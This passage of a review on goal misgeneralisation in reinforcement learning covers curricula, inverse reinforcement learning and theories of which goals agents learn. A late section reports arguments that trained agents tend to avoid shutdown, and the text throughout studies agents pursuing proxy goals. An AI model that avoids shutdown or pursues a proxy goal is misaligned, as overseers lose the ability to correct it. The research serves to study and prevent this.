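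In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the max-latest estimator did worse than domain randomisation. Suppose a level has ten keys and three chests, and the agent has never opened more than one chest. Ignoring discounting, its best return so far and its current return are both 1, so its estimated regret is 0, although its true regret is 2. An estimate of 0 gives the adversary no incentive to keep the level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give essentially this explanation, saying that an agent is unlikely to get a high return by chance in levels with so few chests. In the cheese environments, a single lucky visit to the cheese is enough to reveal the return the agent is missing. ACCEL may have suffered more than PLR because it was freer to follow the wrong estimates.

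More recent work has not removed this difficulty. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) explains that exact regret is impractical to compute in complex environments because it requires the optimal policy. According to *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one method approximates this policy by training a new agent for every setting it evaluates, so with limited computing power, it must evaluate fewer settings to get better estimates. Another approach replaces regret with "learnability", p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate in a level. Learnability is highest when the agent succeeds half the time, and 0 when it always succeeds or always fails. If a mouse never reaches cheese outside the corner, the levels it most needs to train on would therefore have a learnability of 0. Abdel Sadek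 and colleagues note that nobody had studied learnability as a remedy for goal misgeneralisation.

### A map of return by cheese position

Averaged over 256 levels, an agent that succeeds half the time in every level scores the same as one that always succeeds in half of them and never in the rest. To distinguish these cases, Abdel Sadek and colleagues used the batches of 122 levels mentioned earlier, in which only the position of the cheese varies. For one agent from each training set-up in Cheese in the Corner, they drew a map of the maze and coloured each cell by the average return the agent earned when the cheese was there.

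As α rose, or as the training method became more advanced, the mouse generally found the cheese in more of these cells. Many agents between the worst and the best found it in some positions and missed it in others. Some of these failures remained even with methods that did well on average.

Neither "it seeks the cheese" nor "it seeks the corner" describes such an agent everywhere. Suppose a mouse reaches the cheese when the cheese is in any of 90 cells and goes to the corner when the cheese is in any of the other 32. The cheese hypothesis is correct for 74% of the cheese positions and the corner hypothesis for 26%. A researcher who tests three positions at random has about a 40% chance of seeing three successes. After those successes, the calculation used earlier for the 5 by 5 grid would give odds of 729 to 1 for the cheese hypothesis, but only because it included no third hypothesis.

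The map describes this mouse accurately, but only for one set of walls and one starting cell. A rule such as "it goes to the cheese if the cheese is within eight steps, and otherwise to the corner" would be more useful, because a researcher could test it in a new maze. Abdel Sadek and colleagues don't offer such a rule, and one may be hard to find. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn et al. found that agents in a simple environment generally pursued a mixture of goals, and that the choice between goals was often inexplicable. Dorn et al. suggest that subtle features of the environment determine which goal an agent pursues.

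A low return on the maps shows that the mouse missed the cheese, but not whether it went to the corner or got lost on the way. Abdel Sadek and colleagues checked that agents with low returns usually reached the corner, but only across whole batches of levels, not for each cell on the map. They also ran each position for only 512 steps, as few as four episodes if the mouse never finds the cheese, so a small blind spot could be partly due to chance.

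### What makes the wrong goal likely

Robustness can depend heavily on inductive bias, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues found in Cheese on a Dish. The agent sees the maze as a stack of grids, each marking the positions of one kind of object. The main experiments used six identical grids for the dish and only one for the cheese, to encourage the agent to learn the proxy. With only one dish grid, every method was fairly robust, including domain randomisation, even at low values of α. Adding more dish grids made domain randomisation much more likely to fail.

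The levels, rewards and values of α were the same in each case, so Theorem 1 applied equally to all of them. Only the way the dish looked to the network had changed. The 1% threshold was therefore found for one environment with six dish grids, and a designer can't use it as a general safety margin.

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, offer a theory of when learning favours the simpler policy even though its regret is higher. For an idealised learner that has seen n episodes, they derive a score for each policy that is approximately

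n × regret + λ log n,

where λ measures the policy's complexity and the learner prefers the lower score. Regret is multiplied by n but complexity only by log n, so a simple policy with higher regret can win early in training and lose later. The change comes when n / log n equals the difference in complexity divided by the difference in regret.

This suggests that the learner takes longer to prefer the right goal when α is smaller. The corner-seeking mouse has extra regret only when the cheese is elsewhere, so the difference in regret is proportional to α. Suppose the cheese-seeking policy has a λ that is 30 higher, and the corner-seeking policy has 0.3 more regret on average in levels with randomly placed cheese. At α = 0.1, the difference in regret is 0.03, and the learner switches to the cheese-seeking policy after about 9,100 episodes. At α = 0.01, where the distinguishing levels are ten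 times rarer, the difference is 0.003 and the switch takes about 117,000 episodes, or about 13 times as long.

Elliott and colleagues tested the theory in a simplified Cheese in the Corner, with 11 by 11 open cells and no inner walls. This version has only 14,520 states, so they could calculate regret exactly. In one run, the cheese was in the corner in about a third of the episodes and anywhere in the grid in the rest. The mouse first learned to move up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. It then learned to head for the top-left region, passing through the cheese on the way if it could, and finally to go straight to the cheese. At each change, regret fell sharply and the estimated complexity of the policy rose.

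The same agent began with something close to the habit hypothesis, and a researcher who tested it at different times would have reached different conclusions about its goal. This supports the idea that learning moves from simple policies to better ones. But Elliott and colleagues acknowledge that the exact relationship between their idealised learner and ordinary network training is unknown, so the formula can't yet predict how many episodes a real agent needs. Researchers can also estimate likelihood by training many agents and observing what they do, as Brown and Young did with over 100 training procedures.

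### When the levels or the rewards are missing

The regret methods can help only if distinguishing levels are available during training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the training program can produce these levels, though not that the designer can recognise them in advance. At α = 0, the standard versions of PLR and ACCEL had none to find, and they failed. ACCEL succeeded at α = 0 when its random changes could move the cheese, and equivalent changes worked in the other two environments. Someone had to include the cheese's position among the things that could change. If a designer builds a simulator in which the cheese is always in the corner, no adversary can move it, and Theorem 2 doesn't cover a deployment in which the cheese is elsewhere.

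A second assumption is that the reward is correct in distinguishing levels. The designer may never have considered these rare situations, so mistakes in the reward function are especially likely to go unnoticed there. Suppose a programming error rewards the mouse for reaching the corner, instead of the cheese, in one training level out of 10,000. This would barely affect domain randomisation. But a mouse that seeks the cheese has high regret under the faulty reward in that level, so a regret-maximising adversary would select it repeatedly, just as it would a distinguishing level with a correct reward, and train the mouse to go to the corner there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the true goal as uncertain in such levels and try to encourage safe behaviour despite that uncertainty.

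## Inferring a reward function and using it in a new grid

In the tests described so far, a person guessed what the agent was pursuing, such as the cheese or the corner, and then built a level to check the guess. Guessing is hard when an agent finds the cheese in some positions and misses it in others for no obvious reason. An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm can instead infer a hypothesis from recorded behaviour, and a researcher can then test that hypothesis in a new grid.

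Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) point out in *Supervised Reward Inference* that when the effects of actions change, a researcher can train a new policy on an inferred reward. Training a network to copy the agent's moves would be simpler and would need no reward function, but they note that the copied actions become wrong after such a change.

### From recorded moves to a reward function

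Most methods start from the Boltzmann formula, under which costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. If Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, the probability of each action is

P(a|s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ(s, b)),

where the sum covers all the actions b available in that state and β is the reliability setting, as before.

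Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combine this formula with Bayes' rule. The calculation has five steps.

1. Give every candidate reward function a prior probability.
2. For each candidate, work out Q for every action in every state.
3. Convert these values into action probabilities with the Boltzmann formula.
4. Multiply together the probabilities of all the moves the agent made, then multiply the product by the prior.
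5. Rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

In the three-cell corridor, with β = 10 and γ = 0.9, the cheese reward gives a probability of 0.71 for going right from the left cell and 0.87 for going right from the middle cell, so a direct walk to the cheese has a probability of about 0.62. Under a reward of zero everywhere, each move has a probability of 0.5 and the walk has a probability of 0.25. One walk therefore multiplies the odds of the cheese reward over the zero reward by about 2.5, and five walks multiply them by about 93. The walks do not favour the cheese reward over the shaped reward of 18 and −19, because both rewards give every move the same probability.

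Even a small grid has far too many possible reward functions to list, so Ramachandran and Amir's program takes a random walk through them. It changes the reward of one state slightly, recalculates how well the new reward function explains the moves, and tends to accept changes that improve the explanation. It spends most of its time at the more probable reward functions, and averaging the ones it visits gives a single reward function for planning. Ramachandran and Amir show that planning with this average maximises expected return, and Schwarzer and colleagues generalise the result.

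*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) instead assigns probabilities to whole routes. The probability of a route ξ is proportional to exp(R(ξ)), where R(ξ) is its total reward. R is usually a weighted sum of features, such as how often the route enters each kind of cell. The algorithm starts with some weights, calculates how often each feature would occur under them, and compares these frequencies with those in the record. It raises the weight of any feature that occurs more often in the record, lowers the weight of any that occurs less often, and repeats this until the frequencies match. Of the many distributions over routes that match the recorded frequencies, the resulting one has the highest entropy, meaning that it adds as few assumptions as possible beyond those frequencies.

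In the cheese example, suppose the features are "reaches the cheese" and "reaches the top-left corner", and both weights start at zero. Every route in the training level that has one feature also has the other, so each update changes both weights by the same amount, and the final reward gives the cheese and the corner equal weight. Nothing in the record supports this even split, which is due entirely to the equal starting weights. If one weight had started higher, it would have stayed higher.

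### Three tests of an inferred reward

A researcher can test an inferred reward in three ways. The first is to check how well it explains held-out moves from the same kind of level. The second is to change the grid and check whether the reward predicts the agent's actions there. The third is to plan with the reward in the changed grid and measure how much return the resulting behaviour earns.

Like the held-out levels, the first test can't expose the half-cheese, half-corner reward. The second test can, but even a correct reward isn't enough to predict every move. At the start of the 5 by 5 grid, going up and going left are equally good, so a prediction of the first move based on the correct reward is right only half the time.

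The third test allows for such ties, but it requires a true reward to measure the return. Benchmarks have one because researchers program the demonstrators, the agents whose behaviour the algorithm sees. With a trained network, the researcher does not yet know the goal. If the mouse seeks the corner, a policy that optimises a correct description of that goal will earn little under the designer's cheese reward, so the third test would reject a correct hypothesis.

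### A reward model that checked whether the goal had disappeared

A reward model can match the true reward on its training data while computing something quite different. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) showed this in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, using a gridworld that the agent sees as an 11 by 11 pixel greyscale image. A goal block appears at random in the top-left or bottom-right corner, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for moving onto it. The researchers recorded an expert policy and trained a network to predict the true reward of each step from the images before and after it, which should be easier than inferring the reward from behaviour.

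The network's outputs closely matched the true reward on steps from this environment. To find out how it worked, Michaud and colleagues drew saliency maps, which show how much the output changes when each pixel changes slightly. A correct calculation would use the first image to find the goal and the second to see whether the agent now covers it. The maps showed that the network depended almost entirely on the second image. They therefore guessed that the network had learned a simpler rule, outputting 0 if a goal block is visible after the step and 1 if not. This rule works in the training environment because the only way to make the block disappear is to stand on it.

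They tested the guess with artificial pairs of images. When they removed the goal, the network gave an output close to 1, although the agent had reached nothing. When they added a second goal and put the agent on one of the two, the output was close to 0 instead of 1. With many goals in the image, the output was a large negative number.

Michaud and colleagues then built an environment with goals in both corners. The reward model's outputs were wrong throughout, at about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly below 0 otherwise. Yet policies trained on these outputs earned almost the same true return as policies trained on the true reward, probably because a small penalty for every step that doesn't reach a goal also makes it best to reach one quickly. The model therefore passed the third test. They could only imagine a grid where it would fail badly, one with an object that removes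 all the goals when touched. An agent trained on the model's outputs would go to that object and earn nothing under the true reward.

Saliency maps alone would have been misleading, because they show which pixels affect the output but not whether the change affects behaviour. Multiplying every reward by 100 changes all the outputs but leaves the best actions the same, while a small change that swaps the best and second-best states can send the agent somewhere else. The maps helped suggest a rule, which the researchers could then test with artificial images and a new environment.

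### Demonstrators in grids with moved walls

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, used two of the three tests on the same inferred rewards and got conflicting results. Their grids had 14 by 14 cells, seven of them with a reward or penalty, and moves sometimes slipped sideways. They programmed six kinds of demonstrator, one optimal and five with biases that people also show. For example, a myopic demonstrator considered only nearby rewards, and an overconfident one underestimated the risk of slipping. Each kind also had a noisy version that followed the Boltzmann formula, making 12 in all.

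The researchers tested whether an algorithm could learn a demonstrator's way of planning instead of assuming one. They used a neural network as the planner. To score each inferred reward, they planned optimally with it and measured the return as a percentage of the maximum. Averaged over all 12 demonstrators, assuming an optimal planner gave 67.0% and assuming a Boltzmann planner gave 79.7%. When the network first learned to plan from 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards, the average rose to 89.5%.

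They also moved the walls, kept the rewards in place, and counted how often each inferred reward and its planner predicted the demonstrator's action. The results for the optimal demonstrator were as follows.

| Planner used to infer the reward | Return from planning | Actions predicted after the walls moved |
|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation, close to optimal | 98.1% | 25.7% |
| Network trained to be optimal | 87.3% | 61.3% |
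| Network trained on tasks with known rewards | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Network trained together with the reward, starting near-optimal | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Network trained together with the reward, with no such start | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The method that predicted best inferred a reward that was almost useless for planning. The reward was ambiguous because the planner was unknown too. It only had to produce the right moves with its own planner, and could mislead an optimal one. Its return was the same 2.6% for all 12 demonstrators, which suggests that planning with it led to much the same behaviour whoever gave the demonstrations.

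The exact calculation had the opposite result. Its return was the best, but its predictions were barely better than the 20% accuracy of guessing randomly among five actions. Shah and colleagues note that ties between equally good actions make high accuracy difficult. But every method faced the same ties, and the networks still predicted around 60% of actions correctly, so there must be another cause. The return was high because an agent in these grids can do very well by finding the single best cell and staying there. An inferred reward can therefore be wrong about most other cells without lowering the return much.

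The two scores also differ because Shah and colleagues moved the walls only for the prediction test. They did not report how much return the inferred rewards would earn in the altered grids. The most direct test of a claim that an agent behaves as if it maximises a certain reward would be to give that reward to a planner that does maximise it, then compare the planner's behaviour with the agent's in the new grid. A good score that depends on an unusual planner does not support such a claim.

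The exact calculation also did badly when its assumption about the planner was wrong. Its return fell from 98.1% for the optimal demonstrator to 8.7% for the noisy version.

Schwarzer and colleagues reran the benchmark with a method that has no planner. They trained a network to infer the reward of every cell from a demonstrator's whole policy. In each of 30 trials, they used 5,000 policies with known rewards for training and 2,000 for validation, then inferred the rewards behind another 1,000. Planning with the inferred rewards earned close to the maximum return for every kind of demonstrator. These returns always matched or beat those of the known-reward method from 2019, whose returns ranged from 79.2% to 98.8% in the original study. They compared the methods only by return, so the rerun does not resolve the conflict with the prediction test.

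Using this method on a trained mouse would require thousands of similar mice whose goals are known. Training that many in a small grid is feasible, but labelling each mouse with its training reward would assume that none had misgeneralised by learning a different goal.

### Lava on a map drawn without lava

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies similar reasoning to a reward function a designer has written. It treats the function as evidence about what the designer wants, but only in the environments the designer had in mind. In the main example, a designer chooses rewards that make an agent behave well on terrain with grass, dirt paths and a target. The agent then has to cross a map that also contains lava, which the stated reward does not penalise because the designer never thought of it.

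The method assumes that the designer is more likely to choose a stated reward if optimising it in the training environment gives a high return under the true reward. In symbols, the probability of stating reward r̃ when the true reward is r is

P(r̃ | r) ∝ exp(β × the true return, in training, of an agent that optimises r̃).

Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward. The training environment had no lava, so the agent would have behaved equally well there whatever the true value of lava. The stated reward therefore gives no evidence about that value, so the agent remains as uncertain about it as before.

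An agent that is uncertain about the reward for entering lava may still enter it. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, the direct route takes four steps and crosses one lava cell, and a detour takes six steps. The agent considers rewards of −10, 0 and +10 for entering lava equally likely. These average to 0, so the expected return is −4 for the direct route and −6 for the detour, and an agent that maximizes expected return crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the agent draw a sample of possible true reward functions and pick the route with the highest worst-case return. The worst case is −14 for the direct route and −6 for the detour, so the agent takes the detour.

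This caution would also make the agent avoid new kinds of terrain that were harmless or valuable. The method addresses faulty reward functions rather than goal misgeneralisation, but the same reasoning applies to a hypothesis about a trained agent. If an algorithm infers a reward only from levels with the cheese in the corner, its estimate for levels with the cheese elsewhere reflects the algorithm's assumptions, so the researcher should remain uncertain about what the mouse will do in those levels.

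### Rewards that depend only on the state

Fu, Luo and Levine (2018), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, try to separate the underlying reward from any shaping mixed into it. They train two networks against each other. One produces behaviour, and the other tries to distinguish it from the demonstrator's. The second network scores a step from state s to state s′ as

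f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The terms with h have the form of potential shaping, so they can absorb any shaping needed to fit the data. The researcher then discards h and uses g, the reward for being in a state, to train an agent in a new environment. In one test, Fu and colleagues inferred a reward in a small maze and then moved the walls so that the agent had to take a different route to the goal. Agents trained on the state-only reward reached the goal, but rewards that also depended on actions did not transfer reliably.

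Fu and colleagues prove that g recovers the true reward, up to a constant, under three conditions. The true reward must depend only on the state, each action must always have the same effect in a given state, and a chain of links must join every state to every other. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state. The corridor discussed earlier meets the third condition.

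A simple grid can fail this condition. Suppose a 6 by 6 grid has no outer edge, so that a mouse leaving on one side reappears on the other, and the mouse has to move at every step. If the cells are coloured like a chess board, every move takes the mouse to a cell of the other colour. No cell leads to both colours, so no chain of links joins the black cells to the white ones. With γ = 0.9, a potential of 10 on black cells and 0 on white ones adds −10 to the reward of every black cell and 9 to that of every white cell. These amounts depend only on the cell, so the algorithm may put them in g instead of h. They don't change the best route as long as the mouse keeps moving, because the 9 and the discounted −10 cancel. But if a new level allows the mouse to stand still, a mouse that plans with this reward could stay on a white cell forever, collecting 9 at every step.

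The method also assumes that the demonstrator is good at the task. Schwarzer and colleagues tested it on a simulated robot arm, using demonstrations that circled a point on the wrong side of the goal space. The adversarial method scored −1.58, where 0 means no progress and 1 means reaching the goal. Their own method scored 0.93 because it had learned from 1,280 other tasks how such demonstrations relate to the goal.

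### Choosing one reward from all that fit

Without such assumptions, a researcher still has to choose one reward from the many that fit. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) compares three ways of doing this. One is to pick any reward that fits and hope it is right. Another is to choose the policy that does least badly under the worst reward that fits, which can make the agent too cautious and is usually hard to compute. The third, which Lazzati and Metelli prefer, is to take an average of the rewards that fit, which they call the centroid of the set.

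The set of reward functions that fit the agent's behaviour is unbounded, so they must first restrict it. A common choice is to limit every reward to between −1 and 1 and treat the remaining reward functions as equally likely. They prove that this can favour some policies over others before the demonstrator acts. They therefore limit the agent's values and advantages instead, in a way that gives every relevant policy the same weight in the original environment.

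For an optimal demonstrator that always takes the same action in a given state, the average reward function, or centroid, gives that action a reward of 1 and any other action 0 in the states the demonstrator visited. For a demonstrator that maximises reward plus an entropy bonus, the centroid gives action a in state s a reward of log π(a|s), the logarithm of how often the demonstrator chose a in s. Both formulas leave out constants that don't affect the best behaviour.

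Planning with either reward makes an agent repeat the demonstrator's actions. In a 10 by 10 grid, Lazzati and Metelli used a demonstrator that moved right for a few steps and stopped. After they reversed the controls, the policy from the centroid still mostly chose the recorded actions in the states where they had occurred, even though "right" now moved the agent left. In the three-cell corridor, the centroid would give a reward of 1 for choosing "right", which is effectively the action reward that failed there when the controls were reversed.

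Lazzati and Metelli intended the centroid for cases where nothing more is known about the demonstrator, and it does produce optimal behaviour in the original environment. But a person who predicts that the mouse will still go to the cheese is relying on a belief from outside the record, that mice want cheese more than they want to press "right".

Some recent methods use a language model to supply such outside knowledge. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) does this for robot arms that handle objects on a table. A language model compares a person's demonstrations with other movements in the same scenes and writes down what the person seems to want, such as "pack art supplies". When a new object appears, the reward function stays the same, and the language model classifies the object by whether it serves that intent. If it does, the system treats it as the matching object from training, so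 modelling clay counts as a paintbrush. Otherwise, the system treats it as a distraction.

Amin and colleagues tested the system on four tasks with objects absent from training, and measured how often the reward favored the movement in a pair that a person would prefer. The system did 20% better than the next best method in the two more complex tasks and 7% better in the other two. The comparison methods included matching objects by appearance, which can confuse a paintbrush with a broomstick, and matching them by name, which can confuse a paintbrush with a toothbrush. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the language model may describe an intent too broadly or too narrowly, and that the system does not yet abstain when it is uncertain.

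This kind of common sense is less reliable for explaining a trained agent. Given a record of a mouse repeatedly walking to cheese, a language model would probably infer that the mouse wanted cheese, since that is what a person would have meant by the demonstration. The agents in the maze experiments had instead learned to go to the corner. Knowledge of human intentions helps to infer what a designer wanted, but it could lead the model to miss the mistakes that a test for goal misgeneralisation should find.

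### Inferring rewards from an agent that is still learning

Most of these methods assume a fixed policy, but a researcher may also have records from training, when the agent was still making many mistakes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from such a record, which shows the learner's states and actions but not its rewards.

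They first consider a learner whose average regret per step shrinks towards zero. In the simplest case, the learner repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of actions, and the observer predicts that the best action is the one the learner chose last. The total loss from following these predictions is at most 1 more than the learner's own total regret. But they prove that no method can guarantee more than this. For any way of estimating the full reward function, there is a learner of this kind for which the total error grows in proportion to time.

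For example, suppose a mouse chooses between three boxes worth 1, 0.9 and 0, and soon settles on the first. An observer can infer from its later choices that the first box is best, but the mouse would make the same choices if the second were worth 0.1. Its early choices may only reflect the order in which it tried the boxes. If someone then removes the first box, the observer has little basis for predicting which of the other two the mouse will choose.

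The observer can learn more if the learner's choice probabilities gradually approach those given by the Boltzmann formula. With β = 10, the mouse eventually chooses the box worth 0.9 about 37% as often as the box worth 1, since exp(−10 × 0.1) is about 0.37. An observer who knows β can calculate the reward difference of 0.1 from this ratio. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that counting actions is enough to estimate the rewards in this case, with an average error that shrinks over time. A similar result holds when the learner moves between states, but the observer then learns little about states the learner rarely enters.

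These are theoretical results about idealised learners. A gridworld agent that explores less during training usually does not make mistakes at a steady rate, so a researcher should check whether its choices follow the Boltzmann formula before interpreting its mistakes as preferences.

### Reconstructing the rewards behind language models

Researchers can also apply inverse reinforcement learning to language models, where a state is the text so far and an action is the next piece of text. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to produce less toxic text. They then tried to reconstruct the reward from the models' outputs. Because they had chosen the reward, they could compare the reconstruction with the original.

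Their method looks for a reward that scores the trained model's non-toxic outputs above toxic outputs from the model before training. The penalty for scoring a pair the wrong way round grows twice as fast as the benefit for scoring one correctly. The reconstructed rewards classified text as toxic or non-toxic with about 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one. On toxicity benchmarks, new language models trained on the reconstructed rewards performed similarly to or better than those trained on the original reward.

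Training a new model on the reward resembles the third test for gridworlds, but the new model had the same task as the old one. Joselowitz and colleagues also describe their method as robust to out-of-distribution data, based on a simplified experiment with 500 short sentences, each with a subject and an adjective. They varied the proportion of toxic examples used to infer the reward. Even with no toxic examples, the reward reached a precision of 0.64, compared with about 0.74 at best. This shows that the method can cope with an unbalanced record. But varying the proportion of toxic examples is a much smaller change than moving the cheese, because the sentences still had the same form and a toxic adjective still made a sentence toxic.

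To find out which reward the method had recovered, a researcher would need texts in which toxicity appears without its usual signs, or the signs appear without toxicity. A reward for avoiding insulting words and a reward for avoiding insults give the same scores to most ordinary comments, but different scores to a polite threat or a news report that quotes a slur to condemn it. High accuracy on ordinary comments cannot show which of the two rewards the language model had learned.

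## Predicting from the training history which goal will carry over

The odds calculations for the mouse started at 1 to 1 between the cheese and the corner only for convenience. A theory of which goals training tends to produce would give better starting odds. A designer could also use it to spot a likely wrong goal before anyone builds a level to look for it.

### Every fitting reward function equally likely

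The simplest theory is that the agent is equally likely to learn any reward function compatible with its training. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) make this assumption in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions under which the trained agent's action is the best one in every state it visited in training. For CoinRun, the set contains rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end of the level.

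Most reward functions in the set have no pattern in the unseen states, but this assumption still supports one prediction. Krakovna and Kramar prove that if an agent in a novel state can choose to shut down for good, most reward functions in the set make it choose something else.

Suppose a mouse comes to a novel state where it can step into a trapdoor, which ends the episode, or into any of three side cells, where it can stay indefinitely. The trapdoor gives a reward of 0.9 once. The side cells give 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01 for every step the mouse spends there. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward received at every step forever is worth ten times as much as the same reward received once, so the best side cell is worth 0.5 and the mouse takes the trapdoor. Swapping the trapdoor's reward with any side cell's lets the mouse collect 0.9 at every step, which is worth 9, so it avoids the trapdoor.

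None of these cells appeared in training, so the three swapped reward functions fit the training behaviour as well as the original does. Every reward function that sends the mouse into the trapdoor has three such partners, and no two of these functions share a partner. Therefore, at most a quarter of all the reward functions send the mouse into the trapdoor. With n side cells, at least n/(n + 1) of the reward functions keep the mouse out of it.

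The counting argument comes from Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They call a decision-maker retargetable if changes like these swaps can redirect its choices, and they found that many are retargetable even if they don't act optimally.

Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions they would like others to relax. One is that rewards are never negative. If the trapdoor and all three side cells gave −1, the total reward would be −1 for jumping and −10 for staying alive, so the mouse would jump. They also assume that the discount factor is high and that the agent can't return from the novel state to any state from training.

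The random draw is the hardest assumption to defend, because it assigns almost no probability to what agents did in the cheese mazes. In the 5 by 5 grid, a state includes the position of the cheese, so the 25 rewards for each cheese position are drawn independently of the rewards for every other position. If the discount factor is close to 1 and the mouse can stay in any cell, it heads for the cell with the highest reward, which is equally likely to be any of the 25. The chance that it heads for the top-left corner in all 24 novel cheese positions is (1/25)²⁴, or less than 1 in 10³³, and the chance that it heads for the cheese in all 24 is the same.

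Trained mice nevertheless ran to the corner in level after level. This is fairly likely under a much vaguer theory, that agents come to pursue whatever regularly accompanied reward in training. The maze results therefore favour the vaguer theory over the random draw by an enormous factor.

Even if the random draw is wrong about mazes, the result about shutdown would hold under any theory that gave the swapped reward functions about the same probability as the originals. But a theory that favours orderly goals may not give them similar probabilities, since a swap can turn an orderly goal into a disorderly one.

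Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, calls the assumption "Equiprobable Training-Consistent Reward" and rejects it. His example is a person who comes across an unattended albino snake for the first time and could walk away, steal it, kill it or frighten children with it. Under this assumption, the chance of walking away would be at most one half and would fall with every further way to misbehave. Yet someone who has learned not to steal will walk away. Thorstad argues that leading AI systems also learn general features of situations, such as what theft is, and could likewise learn that they should honour shutdown requests. He adds that with infinitely many reward functions, "equally likely" has no clear meaning until someone restricts them, for example by bounding and rounding the rewards.

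Gridworld experiments support only part of this argument. Training clearly constrains what an agent does in states it has never seen. But a mouse that runs to the corner has generalised as systematically as one that runs to the cheese, so agents can generalise systematically without generalising as intended. A useful theory has to predict which goal an agent will learn.

### Simple in which description?

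Training may favour the simplest goal that fits the training history. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a forum post by two participants at an AI alignment summer school, gives a geometric reason for this. Their example is a network with only three adjustable numbers. If a simple goal fixes one of them, the networks that pursue it form a surface in three-dimensional space, while a more complex goal that fixes two leaves only a line. A training process that moves from a random starting point to a nearby solution is more likely to reach the surface than the line.

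The score that Elliott and colleagues derived for an idealised learner, n × regret + λ log n, lets us quantify this. If two policies have the same regret in training, their scores differ only in the complexity λ. When regret grows with the square of the distance from the solutions, λ is 1/2 for the surface and 1 for the line. After 10,000 episodes, the learner would therefore favour the surface by a factor of 10,000^(1 − 1/2) = 100, ignoring constants.

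The forum post applies the idea to experiments others had already run. In CoinRun, "go to the end of the level" is simpler than "pick up the coin and go to the end of the level". In Monster Gridworld, "collect shields and apples" is simpler than "collect shields while monsters exist, and collect apples". Agents trained on short episodes did keep collecting shields. In Tree Gridworld, the agent first chopped regardless of how many trees were left, and only later learned the more complicated rule.

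These examples are less convincing than they look, because the post's descriptions were chosen after the results were known. "Go to the coin" also fits the training in CoinRun, and it is no longer than "go to the end of the level". As with "chorner" and "corneese", the length of a description depends on the language. Which goal the agent learns presumably depends on how easily the network can compute each one from its input. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave the network six copies of the dish's position instead of one, agents became more likely to pursue the dish, although the description "reach the dish" stayed the same.

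It is also unclear whether the goal or the policy should be simple. A network's parameters encode a policy, as the post acknowledges in a footnote, and the post assumes that simple goals generally allow simple policies. This assumption often fails in a maze. "Reach the cheese" is a simple goal, but its policy has to locate the cheese and find a way round the walls, while a very simple policy such as "step up or left" involves no goal.

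Elliott and colleagues avoid this ambiguity because λ is a property of policies. However, researchers estimate λ around a particular setting of a network's parameters, so to compare two candidate policies they need a network that implements each one. This makes λ more useful for explaining what an agent learned than for predicting it. The forum post suggests nudging a trained network at random many times, retraining it briefly and studying how the solutions spread out, but its two writers did not have time to try this.

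One commenter on the post suspected that the order in which a network learns things matters more than how simple they are. Brown and Young varied that order.

### What 298 agents preferred

In Brown and Young's 8 by 8 mazes, each cell has a 20% chance of being a wall. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal object and loses 0.1 for each step that doesn't reach it. The episode ends after 200 steps if the agent hasn't reached the goal. Each training stage lasts 3 million steps and has one goal object, which is black, red or blue and shaped like a cross, diamond, plus or ring, giving 12 possible goals.

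Brown and Young trained one agent on each goal. They then trained copies of each agent in a second stage, one copy for each of the eight red or black goals, which produced another 96 agents. They left out blue second goals because red and blue each occupy one colour channel of the image, so the results would have mirrored each other. They trained a further 190 agents with a distractor, an object that earned no reward, in at least some of the mazes, which brought the total to 298. For testing, they added a colour, green, and two shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond. This increased the number of objects from 12 to 24, which form 276 pairs.

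Nothing in training encouraged any agent to rank all these objects consistently. Yet the rankings described earlier, one for each agent, correctly predicted 89.73% of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties. This is further evidence against the random draw. If each combination of maze and object pair had its own unrelated rewards, a ranking fitted to some pairs would predict the others no better than chance.

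To find out which features mattered, Brown and Young averaged each agent's scores over all objects with a given colour or shape. Shape generally mattered more than colour. The cross mattered most, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, mattered least. But the pattern depended on the particular features. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, whereas one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

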